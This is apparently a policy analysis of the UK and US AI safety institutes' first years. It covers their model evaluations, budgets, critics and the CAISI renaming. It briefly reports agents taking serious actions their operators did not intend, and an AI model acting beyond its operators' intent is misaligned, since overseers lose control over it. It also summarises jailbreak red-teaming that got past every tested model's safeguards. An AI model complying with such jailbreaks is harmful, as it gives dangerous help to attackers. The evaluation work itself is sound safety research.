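The safeguards result got the most attention. The researchers put harmful questions to four of the five models, first plainly and then with a jailbreak. Most models usually refused the plain questions, although Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. With the jailbreaks, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the success rate at 90 to 100%.

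These attacks needed little skill. Some inserted the question into a ready-made template, and others followed a few steps that software could automate. The researchers used one attack per model, developed it on one set of questions and measured it on another, which guards against tuning an attack to the questions used to score it. To check whether jailbreaking made the models less accurate, they used harmless questions on similar subjects and found that accuracy did not fall substantially. The harmful answers were therefore probably as accurate as the models could make them, though the researchers did not mark those answers directly.

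Later tests support the finding. AISI wrote in its December 2025 Trends Report that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that some had become much harder to find. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in one model as in another released six months earlier.

In 2024, an outsider could check only part of this. A technically skilled reader could run the public hacking problems, the GAIA tasks and the public set of harmful questions on any model, and confirm the general finding that simple jailbreaks worked. They could not reproduce the institute's figures without the private questions, the attacks and the models' names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside knew which models the institute had tested, or whether they were the latest versions.

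The institute had good reasons to keep the questions and attacks private. Publishing them would help attackers, and developers might train their models on the answers. Keeping the models anonymous is harder to justify, because customers were already using them. The institute did share detailed findings with each developer to help it improve its model. By 2026 the institute was publishing results under a model's real name, including results on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Serious testing evidently doesn't require anonymity, though in 2024 it may have been a condition of the companies' cooperation.

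### Inspect

Hogarth's fourth report also announced that the institute had released Inspect, the software it had used for the May tests. A tester supplies questions or tasks and a method of marking the answers. Inspect gives the questions or tasks to a model, provides tools such as a code interpreter where needed, and records the results. AISI made the code free for anyone to use or alter.

TIME reported in January 2025 that Inspect had become popular among businesses and other governments trying to assess AI risks, but gave no figures. Voluntary use suggests that the institute saved other testers some work. It is better evidence of Inspect's value than Hogarth's own claims about his product, because a company that dislikes Inspect can write its own software or use someone else's.

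Inspect also partly provides the common standard that the UK government had found lacking in 2023, because two testers who use it can exchange tests and run them in the same way. They may still choose different tests and disagree about what score should worry them, and a company that runs Inspect on its own model is still assessing itself. Inspect's popularity among testers also doesn't show that any model became safer.

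### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticisms

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its critique on 17 May 2024, three days before the UK institute's first results, after speaking to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations. Its staff argued that the UK institute was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. Ministers had said from the start that the UK institute would not declare any system safe, so it was partly being criticised for not doing a job it had turned down. But no other British body was doing that job for frontier models either.

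One criticism was that testers had too little access to the models. Even when companies cooperated, testers could usually only send prompts and read the answers. They could not inspect the training data, which might show whether a model had learned something dangerous that the tests missed. A company could also give the institute one version of a model and then use another, with altered safety features, in its public products, which the critics called a "bait-and-switch".

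The May results are the best answer to the complaint about prompts. The researchers used only standard access and still got past the safeguards of every model they attacked. Criminals generally have no better access, so testing with standard access is a realistic way to look for weaknesses, but it is much less useful for showing that a model has none. Geoffrey Irving conceded to TIME that the science of evaluations was "not strong enough" to rule out all risks confidently. Testing again after release would reduce the danger of a switch, and the institute had promised to test at both stages. However, readers who don't know which versions it tested can't tell whether it has kept up with the changes.

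The critics also objected to testing models in isolation. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and in what dose, whereas a test of GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on it for a hospital or a school. The critics wanted the institute to work with the regulators of particular industries and to study AI tools that the government was trying out.

The institute had largely accepted the premise. Hogarth wrote in the fourth report that many risks would come from how people deployed a model in a given context, and he announced a programme on society's resilience to such risks. The argument for testing models on their own is that some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, every app built on it may be able to do the same, so it is efficient to test the model once. Other regulators can then handle the risks that depend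 on context. Narayan took this view in April 2026, telling Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. But this works only if those regulators have enough money and expertise, which the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted.

Its most fundamental objection was that the institute had no power to act on what it found. It could not stop a release, demand more tests or require a company to add protections. The critics called for powers to compel access and block unsafe models, and wrote that a testing regime was "only meaningful" if a regulator could refuse approval.

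That criticism goes too far. A developer that learns of an easy jailbreak has its own reasons to fix it, and a minister can learn from a test without being able to ban anything. Britain's air accident investigators can't ground an airline, yet their findings improve safety. But the comparison also supports the critics, because aviation has a strong regulator and frontier AI in Britain had none. The critics were more measured later in 2024. Andrew Strait, an associate director, called evaluations "worth investing in" but warned policymakers against relying on them alone, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*.

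The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued against turning the UK institute into a regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies might well be less candid with testers who could ban their products. This is a good argument for giving the power to block a release to someone else, but a weaker one against a legal right to test, since the voluntary system also puts pressure on the institute to stay friendly with companies. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

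Ministers promised the MPs legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing. But according to Wiggin, the legislation was meant to strengthen the institute's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers, which would have left the companies free to refuse.

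## November 2024: the UK institute's review of its first year

The UK's AI Safety Institute published a review of its first year on 13 November 2024. In it, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung described three lines of work: testing AI models, agreeing global standards with governments and companies, and encouraging other people's safety research. Their main figure was the 16 models the institute had evaluated, but they named none of them and gave no scores.

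Within five weeks, the institute and its American counterpart, US AISI, published more detailed evidence from tests of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their reports include methods, scores and admitted faults, so readers can judge the testing for themselves.

### Counting to 16

Ilott and Leung did not define a model or an evaluation. The tests that are publicly known account for 11 of the 16 models at most:

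- five models that the institute tested in April 2024 and identified only by colours
- Google's Gemini Ultra, unless it was one of those five
- two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June and October 2024
- OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the institute ran for comparison with Claude
- OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, if the institute had begun testing them by mid-November

The total of 16 may also include both thorough and quick evaluations. Running GPT-4o through a set of hacking tasks to get a comparison score takes much less work than attacking a new model's safeguards and reviewing its answers by hand. If the institute counted both as evaluations, the total is a poor measure of how much testing it did.

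It says even less about the effect of the tests, which would need different measures.

| Measure | Public figure | What a high figure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 by November 2024 | The institute has the staff and tools to run tests |
| Models tested before release | At least four by December 2024 | Developers give access early enough to fix problems |
| Models changed because of a test | None published | Tests affect what the public gets |

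The four are TIME's three (Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024. Anthropic also gave the institute that original model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. TIME included its three in the total of 16, but o1 may not belong there because it came out three weeks after the review.

These measures can differ for good reasons. Testing models already on sale lets the institute tell ministers what criminals can use today, even if no developer changes anything. A test before release may find nothing that needs fixing. But the review gives only the first figure, and readers need the third to judge whether the institute made AI safer.

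Ilott and Leung named three methods: automated question sets, expert red-teaming and uplift studies. Uplift studies come closest to measuring the danger that worries governments, because they show how much a model helps a typical user, such as a novice or a computer science undergraduate. But they are slow, because they need human volunteers.

Neither joint evaluation included an uplift study. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledged that studies of people doing practical laboratory work could indicate real-world impact better than the multiple-choice questions they had used.

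### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes published their Claude results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Six days earlier, Ilott and Leung had claimed "several joint testing exercises" with the US government, but this was the first time the two institutes had shared results publicly, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). MLex called the testing parallel. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and helped interpret each other's findings.

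The institutes had "a limited period of pre-deployment access", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST did not give the number of days, and the kind of access is also unclear. When Anthropic released the original version in June, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the UK institute had probably received only shallow access to it, because Anthropic had not mentioned anything deeper. The post contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn down or switch off safety filters.

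Testers first tried a small set of practice tasks, corrected faults in their prompts and software, and then ran the full set. For many tests, they ran the model as an agent. Their software described a task and the available tools, the model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual machine and returned the result. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

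The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The table gives the main scores for Claude and for o1, which the institutes tested next. In the hacking tests, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
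| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these differences are tiny. The UK institute's Claude test included only 14 "apprentice" tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, so 36% against 29% means five solved tasks against four. TIME later reported that Claude was better than any other model the institutes had tested at software engineering that might speed up AI research. The American result supports this fairly well, but its lead in the British test was only two percentage points. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

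The British hacking tests were also mostly easy. Claude solved 90% of the 29 tasks meant for someone with technical skills but no security training. Few tasks were hard enough to test for an experienced attacker's skills, so the suite could show that a model was a competent beginner but gave little information about how much more it could do.

To see how the model might work with a human hacker, UK testers took tasks it had failed and gave it hints or corrected its course when it got stuck. The less help it needed, the more useful it would be to someone who already knew part of the answer. Automated tests can miss this because a model that needs only one hint to solve a task can still score zero without it.

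The UK institute withheld its biology findings and US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons, so the public learned little about one of the gravest risks the institutes had been set up to study. US AISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. Claude scored well below human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about the same as them on reading tables. With access to software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it scored slightly above the experts on questions about those sequences.

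Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards. The UK institute reused, unchanged, an attack it had written for the June version, based on a publicly known technique. Under this attack, the new model complied with 77.8% of requests from a public set of harmful questions on the first attempt, and with 97.8% within five attempts. The attack did not make Claude noticeably less capable, as its score on difficult but harmless science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. Another simple attack raised the model's compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

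The UK institute concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes cautioned that they had not assessed the other ways developers can prevent misuse. They also disclosed problems with their own work. For example, some of the UK software tasks had not run the intended number of times, and some apparent failures by the model may have been technical faults.

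### OpenAI's o1

The institutes' next report came out on 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released o1. The institutes again had access to the model for a limited period, and tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They did not report on safeguards this time. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, US AISI drew on experts from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

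The clearest result came from the American hacking challenges, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Overall, though, it performed about as well as models already on sale, and it did worse than the best of them on the UK institute's software tasks.

That weakness may have come from the test version, which had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) explains that this version also lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. The UK institute wrote that it had too little time to find the upper limit of o1's abilities. This is a serious gap in a test meant to give early warning, because attackers have no such time limit.

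Small tests can also give unstable scores. The technical report gives o1's result on the apprentice tasks as 46% in its summary and 36% in its results section, and NIST's web page has the lower figure. By then there were 13 of these tasks. Six solved tasks would be 46%, and no whole number of solved tasks gives 36%, so the lower figure may be the mistake. Claude's score on tasks at this level had risen from 36% in the November report to 46% in December. A change from 5 of 14 tasks solved to 6 of 13 would produce that increase.

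These weaknesses don't mean the testing was poor. The institutes published enough detail for outsiders to find them, and other researchers could rerun the American hacking and biology questions, which were public. In May, by contrast, the UK institute had withheld even the names of the models. Still, the reports support a more modest claim than "world leading". They show that the institutes could run a respectable set of tests on short notice but had trouble measuring what the newest models could do.

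### Did Anthropic or OpenAI act on the findings?

The institutes gave their findings to both companies before release. NIST's summaries do not mention what the companies did next. The companies' launch documents, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), mention the tests, but OpenAI left out the results.

The reused attack on Claude is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Its first-attempt success rate fell from 98.7% against the June version to 77.8% against the new one. The institutes warned against taking this as evidence that Anthropic had strengthened the model, because the UK team had tuned the attack to the older version, and such attacks usually work less well on a different model. Results from other known attacks were mixed. First-attempt success rose from 25% to 35.7% for one attack, while for another, the share of requests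 on which it succeeded within 20 attempts fell from 53% to 19%.

Four months after the UK institute tested the first version, one of the institute's own attacks still worked on nearly every request within five tries. It is unclear whether the institute had told Anthropic about that attack. If it had, Anthropic either did not try to fix the problem or tried and failed; otherwise, the institute missed an easy chance to help fix it.

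Anthropic may also have had sensible reasons to release the model. Other companies' safeguards were no stronger, as far as the institutes could tell, and the model fell well short of experts on most of the published biology questions. Making a model refuse more often can make it less useful to honest customers.

The institutes could have settled part of this with little extra work by running the same attacks on the public version of Claude and publishing both sets of scores together. A large drop would have been good evidence that Anthropic had acted on the findings, though Anthropic might already have been planning the changes. The institutes did say they planned more extensive tests after release.

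### TIME's verdict

In January 2025 TIME called the institute the most advanced government programme of its kind and credited it with winning the AI industry's respect, but concluded that it had not yet proved it could use its testing "to actually make AI systems safer". The institute often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

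Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, largely agreed about the limits of testing. He told TIME that ruling out dangerous behaviour with more confidence would take far more resources. At the time, the institute had neither the staff nor the equipment to look for dangers in a model's weights. Irving said it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

Leung wanted "a public-interest body that is genuinely representing people" to make decisions about AI, and thought only governments had the legitimacy to do so. Insiders told TIME that a government without its own experts would have little say over the technology.

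This is a good argument for having an institute, and it holds even if no company fixes a flaw. A minister who understands a model may make better decisions about hospitals, policing or cyber defence. But the argument doesn't answer TIME's criticism. Expertise inside government makes AI safer only if ministers or companies act on it, and the first-year review gives no example of a decision that the institute's advice changed.

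Later testimony gives some support to the claim that companies respond. In May 2026 Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that developers try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. Davies was in a position to know, but he was describing the value of his own team's work.

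### Global standards and the missing thresholds

The second line of work was international. The institute provided the staff for a scientific report on AI risk, led by Yoshua Bengio with experts from 30 countries, and it was about to join the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Britain co-hosted, 16 AI companies had committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. (That this matches the number of models tested is a coincidence.)

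Ilott and Leung's most important promise in this area concerned "red lines". In Seoul, 28 international partners had agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable protections, singling out help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. The institute was working with companies, academics and other governments to "flesh out specific thresholds".

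A capability threshold defines a risk precisely enough to test for it. "Helps with biological weapons" is too vague to trigger a response, since a library also helps. A threshold might be that novices using the model complete a certain laboratory procedure twice as often as novices without it. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute was preparing a set of thresholds that could trigger stricter regulation.

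Without them, the scores in the joint reports had no agreed consequence. If Claude had solved 60% of the apprentice hacking tasks instead of 36%, Anthropic and ministers would have had no document setting out how to respond.

Two years later the government still lacked such thresholds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's protections, starting with the lack of risk thresholds and definitions of acceptable harm. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company used its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them.

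The institute may use internal thresholds that it has not published. It also could not have kept this promise alone, because deciding how much risk the public should accept is a political question. The committee wanted ministers to answer it using the institute's evidence. Still, the institute's leaders raised the expectation in 2024, and neither they nor ministers met it.

On 30 November 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international "guardrails", including human control over AI and independent checks on developers. These are principles without numbers. The institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Those standards might include thresholds, which the guardrails lack.

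Burnham's statement is also some evidence for the institute's claim that it gives governments a basis for deciding when to intervene. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he told MPs the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. The prime minister had plainly listened to the institute. But he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyberattack had just crippled the Department for Work and Pensions, so it is hard to say how much difference the institute's advice made.

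### Research by other people

The third aim was to get others to do "orders of magnitude more research" on AI safety. Ilott and Leung gave no starting figure, so nobody could later check whether research had grown tenfold or a hundredfold.

Much of the work listed in the review was also too new to have results. According to the AI Security Institute's dated list of posts, the institute opened grants of up to £200,000 for research on systemic risks on 15 October, and announced a bounty for new tests on 5 November, eight days before the review. It announced 20 grant recipients the following April.

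Inspect, the institute's free testing software, was further along and already had users outside the institute. On the day of the review, the institute also released dozens of ready-made evaluations to run on it. Researchers could now repeat a test without building it first, which probably saved them a good deal of work. However, the institute kept 32 of its 47 hacking tasks private, partly so that the answers would not end up in models' training data.

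### The promise of a statutory footing

The review ended with the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. Ministers made that promise, so it isn't fair to blame the institute for what happened to the plan.

Ministers repeated the plan for a bill in their January 2025 reply to the Commons science committee and in their response to an action plan on AI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The bill never appeared, and there was still no progress on it under Burnham by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

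On 7 September 2026 the AI minister updated Parliament after a summer in which AI agents took serious actions their operators did not intend. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, but listed no frontier AI bill among the government's responses.

A week later, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which recommended dedicated AI legislation and a statutory basis for the institute. The institute works on weapons and hacking, but the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Ministers were no longer promising to carry out the plan that Ilott and Leung had welcomed two years earlier. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the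 government's reply did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for the institute, and said only that it would keep the law under review.

The government had not ruled out legislation. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary". According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

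Later that month ministers took the more concrete step of proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, it could do more for testing than the original promise, which aimed only to strengthen voluntary cooperation. But it would not by itself make the institute independent of ministers, and British officials might struggle to enforce it against an American company, especially if the US government objected.

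The business committee wanted to go further, and in its November report called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to delay or prohibit a model's release. The MPs praised the institute's work as invaluable, but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee either access to new models or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. In his statement twelve days later, Burnham still relied on cooperation, asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

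## 2024 to June 2025: the US institute's record up to its renaming

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) did not publish a review of its first year. It described its work in press releases, speeches, written answers to Congress and slides for a committee that advises NIST. According to these accounts, by the end of 2024 the institute had signed agreements with two leading AI companies, tested a model from each, brought security agencies into its work and drafted guidance for developers. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced in a press release that the institute would get a new name and a partly new job.

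### The Commerce Department's anniversary release

The closest thing to a first-year review of the institute is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, a press release of 30 October 2024. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in Britain, had announced the institute two days after President Biden signed the order.

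The department claimed to have "established, staffed and stood up" the institute and formed an AI safety consortium of about 280 members. It had also released guidance and software, signed agreements with AI companies, and finished testing one new model before its release.

The testing claim holds up. Anthropic had released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight days earlier, and the institute published its results on that model in November. Later in its release, the department wrote that the institute had "begun pre-deployment testing of major new AI models". The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published the same day, contains nearly the same sentence. The plural "models" may also be accurate, if work on OpenAI's o1 had started by then.

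Nobody can check the word "staffed", because neither the department nor Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, gave a headcount. When Kelly addressed NIST's advisory committee in June 2024, her slides, which NIST published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), described the staff only as "top-notch talent" from AI companies, universities and government, working in San Francisco and Washington. Hogarth's totals of years of experience had many faults, but they gave British readers a number to follow.

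According to Kelly's slides, the consortium had over 280 member organisations, so it had not visibly grown by October. A membership count also doesn't show what the members did.

Much of the release was about other parts of the department, such as the patent office. The most forceful measure it described was the department's use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety-test results, training plans and large computing clusters. The UK institute had no power to require such reports. The department did not credit US AISI with this work, but a reader who treated the release as the institute's annual report could easily do so.

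### Up to $10 million from a shrinking budget

In spring 2024, four senators, two from each party, praised that year's spending bill for including $10 million in "initial funding" for the institute, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The money was in effect to come from NIST's other research. In *NIST Budget Update*, Szakal (2024) told the advisory committee that Congress had cut NIST's research programmes from $890 million to $857 million, and that NIST would "reprogram" up to $10 million of what was left.

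NIST was already short of money. In May 2024 its director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing that the agency had frozen hiring and cut its number of students and postdocs (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). She said NIST would meet its deadlines under the executive order, but that things would be "very, very tough" without more money for the institute (Axios, 2024, *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies*).

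NIST asked for $50 million for AI work in the 2025 budget year, of which $40.1 million would go to the institute. NIST (2024) justified the sum in written answers after the hearing, saying that the institute would "pilot" the testing of frontier models before release and that more money would allow it to turn the pilot into "a reliable apparatus". In the same answers, NIST disclosed that it was spending up to $8.5 million a year, slightly less than the institute's whole allocation, on its database of software vulnerabilities, which had fallen badly behind.

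The institute did not receive the increase. In a letter to the House, the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) said that Congress had extended the 2024 funding arrangements in March 2025 until the end of September. The institute presumably continued on about $10 million a year. By NIST's own reasoning, the institute was therefore still piloting its pre-release testing when Lutnick renamed it.

The institute also received some money from a federal fund for modernising technology. In July 2024 the fund gave the Commerce and Energy departments a combined $13.8 million, part of it for the institute and part for work on nuclear emergencies, according to Nihill and Alder (2024) in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

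TIME estimated in January 2025 that the UK institute had around ten times the budget of the American one. The comparison is rough, because TIME used the British taskforce's initial funding rather than a yearly budget, but the gap was clearly large. It makes the American record look better, because US AISI's results in the joint tests of Claude and o1 were about as detailed as the UK institute's. The shortage of money may also help explain why US AISI relied so much on public question sets, which cost less than new ones.

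### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

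*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda are not legally binding. NIST's announcement did not define "major model", specify how many days the testers would get, or say what would happen if a company released a model without sending it to them.

Even so, this was a better basis for testing than the Bletchley text or anything else the UK government had published, because it included two named companies, two signed documents and a date. Within four months, the institute had published test results for a model from each company.

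It is less clear that the agreements gave US AISI access it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic had given the UK institute the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, two months before it signed an agreement with US AISI. Without the agreements, both companies might well have shared their autumn models with US AISI informally. The agreements probably helped most by making access routine, so that Kelly's staff didn't have to negotiate it again for each model. They also covered only two companies. Google and Meta were not part of the announcement, although Kelly said the agreements were "just the start".

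### Draft guidance for developers

In July 2024, nine months after the executive order, the institute released draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the guidelines together with a NIST software package for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

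In October, Locascio (2024) told the advisory committee in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* that NIST had "successfully delivered" five products under the executive order. She listed the guidelines first, although she called them "draft guidelines" on another slide. The White House also credited US AISI and NIST with having "published frameworks" for managing the risks of such models, without mentioning that the guidelines were a draft.

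NIST's AI Innovation Lab, a separate programme, shared the credit for the five products. The July announcement attributed only two of them, the draft to the institute and the software to NIST. The other three covered generative AI, protecting training data and international standards, and NIST had been working on AI standards and risk management well before the institute existed. The institute may therefore have contributed as little as one draft. That is reasonable for a body that had only had a director since February, but much less than a reader would infer from a list of five.

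A draft can still be useful, because companies can comment on it and start following it. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department claimed that any developer had changed its practices because of this draft.

### The October memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce

On 24 October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, which the White House described as the institute's "formal charter". Locascio listed what it asked the institute to do:

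- act as the main point of contact for companies on testing frontier models
- test at least two frontier models before release within 180 days
- publish detailed guidance for developers on managing risks, also within 180 days
- develop or recommend benchmarks for dangerous capabilities by the same deadline
- coordinate with other agencies on classified tests relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
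- send a first annual report on its activities to the president's national security adviser within 270 days.

These commitments had numbers and dates, and were firmer than any the UK institute had ever had. However, Locascio's version of the testing target was somewhat stronger than the original. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the institute had to "pursue" voluntary tests of two models, and only if companies cooperated.

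The 180 days ran out in late April 2025. Only one of the two models in the joint reports with the UK, o1, clearly counts towards the target, because Anthropic released the upgraded Claude two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

According to the legal publication Lawfare, tests under the memorandum would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" (a model's ability to act without human direction). The Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks. Kelly had told the advisory committee in June that the institute would focus first on capabilities that threaten national security, so the memorandum mostly confirmed a choice she had already made.

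On 20 November 2024, the institute set up its main tool for this work, a taskforce it chaired called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: two parts of the Defense Department (one of them the National Security Agency), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Together they would develop new tests, assess risks and attack models to find weaknesses. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

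Setting up a taskforce is closer to an input than an output, but there is some evidence that the members contributed, as experts from several of them helped with the o1 tests that US AISI published four weeks later. If US AISI made a difference that nobody else could have, it was probably through the taskforce, because private testers cannot draw on the Department of Energy's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

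### A new president and a departing director

The institute's position weakened soon after the launch of TRAINS. In January 2025 TIME reported that Trump's election had made the institute's future uncertain, since many Republicans were hostile to bodies that might slow economic growth. Elon Musk was about to help lead an effort to slash federal spending, which threatened a small office without its own budget line. But TIME noted that Musk had long worried about advanced AI, and that many rank-and-file Republicans supported AI regulation focused on national security.

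Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, 20 January. Kelly left on 5 February, just under a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction unclear, and listed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic among her achievements. Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty* gave a similar account.

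Her superior, Locascio, was also leaving, to become chief executive of the American National Standards Institute, a private body, according to NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, October 29, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024). By June 2025 NIST had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt. Six of the seven people on his slide of leadership changes were also "acting" in at least one of their posts, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel. With so many temporary managers, NIST was poorly placed to defend a small programme that the previous president had created.

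### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security", and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the new centre.

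The table compares those tasks with what the institute had been doing or had been instructed to do, according to Kelly's slides, Locascio's list and Lawfare's summary.

| Change | Before June 2025 | Lutnick's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Testing models before release | Evaluations, with no mention of when |
| Dropped | Tests of system autonomy | Not among the named risks |
| Dropped | Basic safety research, for example on how models work internally | Research with companies on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
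| Dropped | Guidance on detecting AI-generated content | Not mentioned |
| Kept | Main government contact for companies on testing | Same |
| Kept | Voluntary agreements with developers | Same |
| Kept | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Same, now called "demonstrable risks" |
| Kept | Voluntary guidance | Same, centred on security |
| Kept | Joint work with defence, energy and security agencies | Same |
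| Added | | Assessing adversaries' AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition |
| Added | | Looking for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| Added | | Resisting foreign regulation of American technology |
| Added | | Ensuring American "dominance" of international AI standards |

In the press release, Lutnick introduced the cyber, biological and chemical risks with "such as", so CAISI could still test for autonomy even though he didn't mention it. The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the list. In 2025 there was already evidence that a model can help a hacker, while the danger that a model might escape human control was more speculative. Staff who had to justify each test as addressing a demonstrable risk would probably find tests for loss of control harder to defend.

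The phrase about testing before release is perhaps the most important omission, because such testing was the main purpose of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The clearest reversal was in foreign policy. Kelly had wanted an international network in which institutes would share research, write common guidance and align their tests. Lutnick wanted CAISI to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI can do both, but British or Japanese institutes might share less with a counterpart that is also instructed to oppose their governments' rules.

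### How deep the change went

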